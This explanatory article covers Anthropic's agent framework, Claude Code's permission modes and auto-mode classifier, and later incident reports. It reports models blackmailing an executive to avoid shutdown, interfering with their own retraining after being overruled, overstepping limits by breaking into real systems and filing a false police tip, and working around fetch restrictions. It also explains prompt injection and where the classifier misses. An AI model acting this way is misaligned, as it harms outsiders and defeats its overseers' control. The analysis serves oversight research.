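# Anthropic's August 2025 framework for safe and trustworthy AI agents

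## What the statement says and how far it binds Anthropic

On August 4, 2025, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, published a short statement of how it intends to build AI agents. An agent is an AI model that takes a goal from a person, chooses its own steps and carries them out with software tools, whereas an ordinary assistant only answers questions. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) sets out five principles: people should keep control of agents and be able to see what they are doing, and agents should act as their users intend, protect private information and withstand attack.

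The framework opens with everyday examples of what agents can do. An agent asked to help plan a wedding might compare venues and vendors and draw up a timeline and a budget. One asked for a board presentation might search the user's Google Drive for sales reports and pull the main figures from several spreadsheets. Businesses were already using Claude as an agent. The cybersecurity firm Trellix used it to sort and investigate security issues, and the financial company Block had built an agent that lets non-technical staff query its data systems in ordinary language.

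Anthropic's main example is Claude Code, its agent for writing, running and editing software. The statement mistakenly says Claude Code was introduced "last year", which from August 2025 would mean 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* announced the product as a limited research preview on February 24, 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) covered the launch that day in a blog post with the same title. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, part of an independent catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, also gives that date, and lists the general release as May 22, 2025. Anthropic was therefore writing its principles after a little over five months of public experience with its first coding agent.

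### How an agent works

The word "agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this in a March filing to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and thought it in some ways healthy while the field is still trying out designs. On April 9, in a post titled *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the company defined an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, deciding for itself how to achieve what the user wants instead of following a fixed script. In practice, the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts the plan and repeats these steps until it has finished the task or needs something from the user.

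The post gives the example of an employee who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude plans to transcribe each photo, extract the vendor and amount, categorize the expense, and submit it through the company's system. It follows these steps until the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude might then notice that it doesn't know what the cap is or what other rules could apply, and pause to ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the employee agrees, Claude reads the policy, updates its plan, and continues. Nothing in the loop itself makes an agent stop and ask, so whether it does depends on how Anthropic trained the model and on what surrounds it.

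Anthropic divides an agent into four components. The first is the model, whose training shapes what it knows and how it behaves. The second is the harness, the software that gives the model instructions, passes on its actions and applies limits. For the receipts, the harness might include instructions to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or never to submit an expense without the user's confirmation. The third is the tools, such as email, a calendar or the expense software. Without them, Claude could read a receipt but not file it. A single action through a tool is called a tool call. The fourth is the environment, which includes the product in which the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach. The same agent has different data and different stakes on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

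Each component makes the agent more capable and is also a place where someone can apply oversight. An attacker can still exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. Most policy discussion, according to the post, is about the model, whereas the August principles are mostly about the harness, tools and environment.

A few more terms recur in Anthropic's writing on agents. A permission prompt is a request that the user approve one action before the agent takes it. In Claude's apps, the user can choose whether each action runs freely, needs approval or is blocked. For example, Claude may be allowed to read a calendar without asking but need approval to send an invitation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. Anthropic created it in 2024 and has since donated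 it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. A connector links Claude to an outside service, such as email or a file store, usually through MCP.

In a prompt injection, the characteristic attack on agents, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping to turn it against its user's wishes. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox where one email says to ignore its instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. In its March filing, Anthropic explained that such attacks are hard to stop because the user never sees the malicious text and the agent cannot reliably tell it from legitimate content. It added that they matter more for agents than for chatbots because a manipulated agent takes actions rather than just giving a bad answer.

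### The five principles

Anthropic first describes a tension between agents' autonomy and human control. Agents are valuable because they work independently, but humans should keep control over how agents pursue their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. For example, an agent that manages expenses might find that a company is overspending on software subscriptions. The finding itself is harmless, but the company would probably want a person to approve before the agent cancels subscriptions or downgrades service tiers.

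Anthropic cites Claude Code's default of read-only permissions. Claude can read and analyze files in the directory where the user started it, but must ask before modifying code or systems. Users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks, and can stop or redirect Claude at any time. The AI Agent Index records much the same arrangement, with prompts for running commands, editing files and reading outside the starting directory. However, Anthropic never defines "high-stakes". It writes that the right balance between autonomy and oversight varies dramatically between situations and probably calls for a mix of built-in and adjustable controls. That seems right, but developers who want to follow the principle still have to work out where the prompts should go.

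Under the transparency principle, people should be able to see how an agent is approaching a problem. Anthropic gives the example of a manager who asks an agent to reduce customer churn, the rate at which customers leave, and then finds it writing to the facilities team about office layouts. Without an explanation, the manager would be baffled. A well-designed agent would explain that churn is 40% higher among customers whose sales reps sit in the noisy open-plan area, so it is requesting noise assessments and proposing to move some desks. The manager could then check the data or object that the noise may not be the cause.

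Claude Code addresses this with a to-do checklist that updates as Claude works, and users can interrupt to question or change the plan. Anthropic admits that it has not settled how much detail to show. Too little leaves people unable to judge whether the agent is on track, and too much overwhelms them. The company says it tries to take a middle course and will need to iterate. The manager in Anthropic's example wants to know *why* the agent is doing something, but a checklist shows *what* it plans to do. The AI Agent Index notes that Claude Code also displays a summary of its reasoning, which comes closer to what the manager needs, though Anthropic does not mention this in the statement.

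In the section on alignment with human values and expectations, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "organize my files". The agent deletes what it takes to be duplicates and moves everything else into new folders. It is trying to help but lacks the context to know that the user wanted something much smaller. Anthropic is more worried about agents that pursue a goal in ways that work against the user, and says its tests of extreme scenarios have produced actions that violated what people wanted.

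This is the only principle for which Anthropic names no product feature. Anthropic says that reliable measures of alignment are hard to build because it is difficult to evaluate both malign and benign causes of bad behavior at once. Until it solves that problem, it writes, control and transparency "will be particularly important". This is sensible, because if nobody can measure whether an agent is pursuing the right goals, someone needs to be able to watch it and stop it. But oversight works only as well as the person doing it, and in the April post Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated permission prompts. By then Anthropic could describe some training aimed at alignment, which puts Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. It still called the pursuit of the right goals one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development.

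The privacy principle addresses the risk that agents can retain information from one task to the next. An agent that helps one department with organizational planning might learn of confidential decisions, then mention them while assisting another department. Anthropic's response is the controls in MCP, which let users allow or refuse Claude a given connector for a given task and grant access once or permanently. Administrators can also decide which connectors their whole organization may use. These controls are useful, but they only govern what an agent can access. The agent in the example was allowed to see the confidential decisions, and its mistake was mentioning them while assisting another department. Data segregation, which Anthropic lists among the steps its customers should take, fits this case best.

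The last principle, security, covers attempts to trick or exploit agents. An attacker might persuade an agent that it must ignore its instructions or reveal private data to achieve its goal, or might exploit a weakness in its tools or subagents (other copies of a model that handle parts of the agent's task). Anthropic lists several defenses: classifiers (models that categorize inputs or actions) to detect misuse such as prompt injection, a Threat Intelligence team that watches for new forms of attack, and a reviewed directory of MCP tools. It promises to "strive" to quickly fix the problems it finds.

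### What kind of commitment it is

Anthropic calls the text "an early framework", writes that "we aim to adhere" to its principles, and plans to revise them as its understanding of the risks changes. The framework sets no threshold at which an agent has to stop for approval and no metric for any principle. Nobody audits the company against it, and there are no consequences if a product falls short.

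Even the firmest wording binds Anthropic very little. The word "must" occurs three times: agents must be able to work autonomously, which is a design aim; Claude Code must ask before it modifies code, which describes the product as it stood in August 2025; and tools in the MCP directory must meet Anthropic's standards, which is a duty on the people who submit them. Most of the concrete material is similar present-tense description, and describing a default does not commit Anthropic to keeping it. The AI Agent Index already records an auto-approve setting under which Claude Code takes several steps without asking.

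Other Anthropic documents have stronger backing than the framework. Claude's constitution describes the values and behavior the company wants from its models and, according to Anthropic, directly shapes their training. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone who submits inputs to its products, and the company can warn, throttle, suspend or cut off people who break it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with catastrophic risks from advanced AI and pairs capability thresholds with planned safeguards, published Risk Reports and outside review.

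The scaling policy is also voluntary, and Anthropic says that some of its goals are not hard commitments. Still, outsiders can check whether a Risk Report has been published and who reviewed it, while the agent framework gives them nothing similar to check. The scaling policy also does not cover the failures that the August statement mostly describes, such as disorganized files or confidential information leaking between departments, because they are far less serious than catastrophes. Anthropic soon set firmer rules for users. In a Usage Policy update that took effect on September 15, 2025, it cited rapid advances in agents and added a section on breaking into computers and networks. The Usage Policy has changed since then, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the latest version to November 12, 2026.

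Anthropic also does not count the framework among its voluntary commitments. It listed eight of these on its Transparency Hub on August 28, 2025, less than four weeks after publishing the statement. They include the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the frontier safety commitments from the AI summit in Seoul, and pledges on elections and child safety. The framework's absence from this list is weak evidence of its status, because all eight are pledges made with governments or outside bodies, and the Responsible Scaling Policy is not on the list either. The July 2026 edition of the hub is better evidence, because in it Anthropic describes its own policies at length, including the scaling policy, the Usage Policy, the constitution and the rules for its MCP directory, and never mentions the agent framework. The AI Agent Index also gives the scaling policy as Claude Code's safety framework.

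Anthropic has not dropped the principles, though. In the April 2026 post, it says the framework guides how it weighs the usefulness of autonomy against the risks. It restates all five principles, works through product decisions for control, alignment and security, and says that transparency and privacy are part of each. The post is more a restatement than the promised revision, because it adds no threshold or test to any principle. It does add an admission that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare agents on their resistance to prompt injection or on how reliably they flag their own uncertainty, and that nobody independently verifies the tests companies run on themselves.

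## Human control and transparency in Claude Code

Anthropic illustrated its control and transparency principles with Claude Code, which in August 2025 was read-only by default, required the user's approval before any change, and showed a live to-do list. Anthropic has since replaced the central part of this design. As of December 2026, new sessions normally start in auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews Claude's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky.

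Anthropic introduced auto mode mainly because of what it calls approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many permission prompts stop looking closely at what they are approving. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 25, 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, called the old default "purposefully conservative" and noted that users could not start a large task and walk away from it.

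### Plan Mode

In Plan Mode, the user reviews the whole approach before Claude changes anything. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, Claude reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, while Claude Code blocks edits to the source files. The user can then approve the plan and let Claude carry it out in auto mode, approve it but review each edit by hand, or send Claude back to planning with comments. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor before approving it.

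This is better for transparency than a to-do list, because the user can object before there is anything to undo. But a plan only covers what Claude expected to do. If Claude runs into something unexpected after the user has chosen the first option, the classifier deals with it. The block on edits doesn't apply if the user started the session with the option of bypassing permissions. Claude still has instructions not to edit while planning, but nothing stops an edit it attempts anyway.

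### How auto mode decides

Each action goes through a fixed sequence of checks, starting with the user's rules. A "deny" rule stops the action, and an "ask" rule brings up a prompt even in auto mode. Claude Code suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as one that lets Claude run any Python script, because they would let commands skip the classifier. Next, it allows file reads and most edits inside the working folder. Everything else, mainly shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and network requests, goes to the classifier.

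The classifier, itself a Claude model, receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and Claude's tool calls apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that Claude can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the tool results because attackers can hide instructions in them. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks context. If Claude cancels a job that the user never named, for instance, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's number or made it up.

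In the March version, the classifier worked in two stages. A quick first pass answered yes or no and leaned towards blocking, and a second pass reasoned through only the actions that the first had flagged. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, adding the second pass cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go further than an employee wanted. Because 17% is only about nine misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

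In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on AmPermBench, their benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests, and measured a miss rate of 81%. They attribute this rate to a different workload and don't regard it as contradicting Anthropic's 17%.

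By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including sending sensitive data outside the project, running code straight from the internet, releasing software to live systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and merging changes that no human has approved. It allows Claude to install software that the project already lists as required and to upload work to the project's own repository (its shared store of code). Anthropic also changes these defaults over time. In March, uploading directly to a project's main branch was blocked, but by September the documentation listed it as allowed, subject to checks on the content.

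Users can add limits in ordinary language. If a user tells Claude to wait for a review before deploying, the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude judges that the condition has been met. However, the classifier rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee.

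When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task. The user sees a notice and can retry the action with manual approval. In most sessions, the only reason Claude receives is the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", which does little to explain the decision.

Auto mode pauses and permission prompts return after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This safeguard is limited because any allowed action resets the count of three, and a single approval at the prompt resumes auto mode. In an unattended run, where nobody can answer a prompt, Claude Code blocks the action and Claude keeps working.

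### How people supervised Claude under the old default

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on February 18, 2026, describes how people used Claude Code while manual approval was still the default. It draws on two sources. The first is Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on Claude. This data covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can examine only individual tool calls, not the longer tasks they belong to. The second is Claude Code itself, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, but this data covers a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

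People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

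That is plausible, but the interruptions don't clearly support it. People gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help. A person who approves every step also has less need to interrupt, since they can refuse at the prompt. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals rather than add to oversight.

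Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses matter because people seemed less involved in complex tasks. On the public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones. Anthropic warns that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

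All these figures come from one company's customers, and Claude did the labeling. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. In validation, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% are upper bounds. The comparison by experience is also limited because people who reach 750 sessions are unusually keen users and may have been more willing to trust Claude from the start.

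### The evidence for changing the default

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team subscriptions. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*, a notice on the technology site 9to5Mac, that the change took effect on August 14. Anthropic presents the evidence for the decision in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

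By then users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because most prompts are for safe commands that a careful reader would also approve, and users normally ask for a better plan by rejecting the current one.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that the old default of asking for approval before every change wasn't working, because many people had largely bypassed it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving shell commands in advance, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to let Claude run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

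Anthropic's main experiment involved 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode alone caught 800 of the commands and testers alone caught 6, which means both caught 137 and neither caught 110.

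| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, they would together have caught 943, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. They also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

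The testers had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them more careless than a developer working on a live product, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. A more important limit is that the study compares auto mode with people clicking through a stream of prompts, so it provides little evidence about someone who reviews a few important actions carefully.

The tester study also measures only how well automated reviewers stop unauthorized actions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen et al., 2026) argues that reviewers should be judged both on this and on how well they let authorized actions through. The best figure Anthropic has published on letting authorized actions through is the 0.4% false alarm rate from March, which comes from its own employees.

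Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment because the sample included only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm.

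A difference in flagging rates alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose one session in a thousand is seriously harmful in either mode, and the safety systems flag 20 manual sessions per thousand but 40 auto mode sessions. Then 5% of the flagged manual sessions would be harmful, compared with 2.5% of the flagged auto mode sessions, even though both modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have included more jobs where serious harm was possible.

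The programmer Simon Willison, who had covered Claude Code's launch, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a blog post named after Anthropic's, that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behavior. But Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's tests against prompt injection, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

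### Whether people are still in control

Under the control principle, humans should have control especially before high-stakes decisions, and auto mode's list of blocked actions is the closest Anthropic has come to defining such decisions. Judging by the tester study, the classifier stops far more of these actions than people did by clicking through prompts. If the principle is meant to prevent serious damage, the new default probably serves it better than the old one.

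But the principle calls for a human to decide, and in auto mode that often doesn't happen. When an action is blocked, Claude usually finds another route without asking anyone. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" in safety for people who had been reviewing every action properly. In August, it still advised users to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

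Nobody approves routine changes in advance. The risk of lasting damage is modest, since developers can usually reverse edits to a project's files. However, the framework also addresses agents that do something harmless but unwanted, like the one that restructured a user's files when asked to organize them. Manual prompts gave people some chance to correct this. At a rejection rate of 3%, a user who sees fifty prompts will reject one or two. Anthropic doesn't report the reasons for these rejections, but a classifier that looks for danger won't block a safe action because the user dislikes it or wanted a different approach.

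According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also "nudges" Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions depend on it. This smaller feature is the hardest part of the new default to reconcile with the principle, because in the February study Anthropic had called such stops an important kind of oversight and encouraged other developers to train their models to ask. Auto mode removes most prompts and also discourages the questions that might have made up for their loss.

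Users can still interrupt Claude, write their own rules or switch back to manual approval. In the February study, Anthropic argued that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene, and it opposes laws requiring approval of every action for the same reason. But people can only intervene in what they notice, and much of the appeal of auto mode is that they can leave Claude running for hours. Approving a plan before switching to auto mode seems the best available compromise, because people do push back when they review plans, but Anthropic has made only auto mode the default.

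The statement doesn't reflect any of these changes. In early October 2026, Anthropic's page still described the old read-only default, a description that had been wrong for most subscribers since August. Later that month, the opening of the engineering post on auto mode still described approval prompts as Claude Code's default. By December, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, no longer restricted to certain subscriptions. Organizations can still choose a different default or turn auto mode off.

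Auto mode has spread beyond programming. In an October 22 update, Anthropic announced that it would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. The data in the August post is specifically about Claude Code, so it supports this step only indirectly. An email to a client is harder to take back than a code change, and Anthropic observed in February that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release.

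### Subagents

Oversight also becomes harder when Claude hands parts of a task to subagents, which can work at the same time. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the task description before a subagent starts, each action while it runs, and its full action history when it finishes. The first check is necessary because the main agent's instructions to a subagent appear where a user's message normally would. Anything the main agent had decided on its own would otherwise look like a request from the user.

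These checks do little to help a person follow the work. A to-do list and a stop button suit a single line of work, where the user can read each step as it happens. With several subagents running at once, the user would have to follow them all and understand how their work fits together. Claude can start a subagent without asking, even in manual mode, according to Anthropic's December documentation. If the final check finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the subagent's results and sends them to the agent that delegated the task, so another copy of the model reads the warning first.

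## Unintended actions, privacy and attacks

The framework's section on alignment describes two ways an agent can go against its user's wishes. In the first, an agent misreads a request and reorganizes the user's files too drastically. It would have done the right thing with more information, which it could have got from a question or a clearer instruction. In the second, an agent works against its user. This is harder to deal with because the agent may understand exactly what the user wants and do something else. Asking it for an explanation may not help if it has a reason to hide what it did.

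### Misalignment in constructed scenarios

Anthropic bases its worry about agents that work against their users on "testing of extreme scenarios", but doesn't name the tests. It almost certainly means its June 2025 study of agentic misalignment, published about six weeks earlier. In the central experiment, Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude learned from the emails that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Claude often blackmailed the executive, and so did other companies' models in the same position. Among the leading models whose results Fortune (2025) reported, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate, at 79%. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die.

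The rates show that safety training hadn't ruled out blackmail. They don't indicate how often an agent would do this in a real office, because the researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown.

A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described four more failures, again in simulations. They distinguish agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues its own aim against instructions, from harmful compliance, in which it carries out a harmful request. The August statement's section on alignment doesn't really cover harmful compliance, since the user gets what they asked for and other people are harmed.

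In one scenario, an AI lab wants to train away some of a model's internal representations of itself. The agent running the experiment has objected, and the team has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. None of the five Claude models tested interfered covertly, but they often did so openly, for instance by pausing the job and telling the team. Claude Opus 4.7 interfered openly in 2 of 20 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13. This only partly meets Anthropic's principles, because the team could see what had happened but the agent had still overridden a decision that people had already made.

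In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing a startup. It sent investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, drafted a reply that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and later removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, GPT-5.5 recognized the fraud and leaked details from the laptop to the lawyer. Refusing and explaining why would have been better in both runs.

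In one of the remaining two cases, agents mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later, and in the other they coached people to disclose confidential information. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on what appears to be a version of the coaching case, in which Claude kept raising a safety problem after a simulated Anthropic chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau questioned what such deliberately constructed scenarios can prove.

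These scenarios provide fairly little evidence of how often such failures occur. Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, and they warn that twenty runs per model are too few to rank the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs. The scenarios are more useful as targets for training, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the original blackmail behavior.

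### Training Claude to ask

In its April 2026 post, Anthropic says it expects two risks, misread intent and prompt injection, to intensify as agents become more capable. Its main remedy for misread requests is to train Claude to check what the user meant. Reinforcing pauses in ambiguous situations makes Claude more likely to pause in similar ones, so over many examples it should learn which gaps it can fill itself and which it should ask about. Under its constitution, Claude should also take particular care just before potentially destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

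Anthropic's February usage study found that Claude asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, but this doesn't show that it asks at the right moments. The training can help only when Claude notices that something is unclear. An agent that is confident two files are duplicates has no reason to ask before deleting one. In many automated runs, there is also nobody to ask.

### Incidents in real systems

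Starting in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases in which Claude had affected real systems and organizations. All of them occurred during tests or Anthropic's internal use.

The most serious incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In each test, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, and in August it found a fourth, from January.

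The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case on August 4 in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organizations.

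All of these cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards that block hacking work in Anthropic's generally released models. Testers switch these safeguards off to measure what a model can do. The incidents are good evidence of how the model behaves without them, but they don't give a failure rate for ordinary products, especially since the exercises told Claude to break into something.

Anthropic changed its mind about what caused the incidents. In July, it considered the first three closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now diagnosed two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively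 to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence for biased reasoning comes partly from resampling, in which researchers change the information a model sees and rerun it from a point in the original session. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool outputs without the rest of the session, were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence, but its involvement in the task distorted its judgment.

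Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it almost never questioned that assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This is close to an ordinary misreading, which the model could have avoided by asking one question.

Both models tried too hard to do what their instructions asked, which harmed outsiders. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, so neither model fits the description of an agent that works against its user. Claude's constitution already covered something very similar. Under it, Claude should avoid motivated reasoning when it meets an obstacle and be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real. The written guidance was sound, but training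 hadn't made the model follow it reliably.

Newer models act harmfully less often, but still too often. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these numbers, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

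Anthropic suspects that part of the cause is training tasks that reward cheating. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's released models did nothing as severe. In the spring, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for cheating, broken tasks or other faults, and withdrawn them for repair. However, the September assessment found no single root cause, and biased reasoning didn't become more common during the training runs it examined.

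The company also paused some tests and training while it added monitoring that blocks attempts to leave a test environment. It now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise is solvable, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. Testers should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

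### The October report

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases in four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages

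The best-known case is a false police tip. Anthropic had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and used the page's form to claim it might have information. Police later found that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

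The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the report at length. Anthropic thought Claude was producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. That is believable, and it makes the case a real-life version of the file-organizing example. Most people would have known without being told not to send a made-up tip to a murder inquiry, but a list of prohibitions can't include every such case.

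Anthropic attributes most of the other cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic says it trains Claude to do the opposite and pause. Persistence is also uncomfortably close to what Claude is supposed to do in Claude Code after auto mode blocks an action, which is to look for another way to do the job. Finding a permitted alternative is useful, but Claude has to recognize when the block was meant to rule out the goal as well as the method.

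Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents, but Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The New York Times reported that Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form, none of which went through (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behavior.

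### Privacy

When a user grants one-time access to a connector, Claude has to ask again next time. Permanent access makes sense for a calendar that Claude reads every morning, but nobody reconsiders it when the task changes. If a user grants permanent access to a mailbox to find one invoice, Claude can still read that mailbox during unrelated work. Administrators' control over connectors protects even careless users, but it is coarse, because a connector that one team needs may expose records that another team shouldn't see.

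Permissions do little to protect information once Claude has read it, as in the framework's example of confidential decisions leaking between departments. In the fraud simulation, GPT-5.5 had legitimate access to the founder's files, and no access control would have stopped it from repeating their contents to the lawyer. Anthropic has since proposed its own terms for harm that agents do within their permissions.

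The framework doesn't discuss what user data Anthropic itself keeps. On August 28, 2025, 24 days after publishing the framework, the company announced that it would ask people with Free, Pro and Max accounts whether it could train models on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. It keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and 30 days if they don't. The change doesn't apply to business services or the API. The notice describes a free choice, but TechCrunch reported at the time that the switch shown to existing users was already set to "on". The choice matters more for people who use agents than for those who chat casually, because a coding session can contain much of a private project.

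Anthropic said that the consumer data would also help it detect scams and abuse, so privacy can conflict with security. Some businesses use Claude under zero data retention, which means Anthropic generally doesn't store their prompts or Claude's answers. This protects them if someone breaches Anthropic or demands its records. But an attacker can spread misuse over many requests that each look harmless, and Anthropic can't connect them without stored records. Anthropic presented its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026 and is developing them with customers to try to address this conflict.

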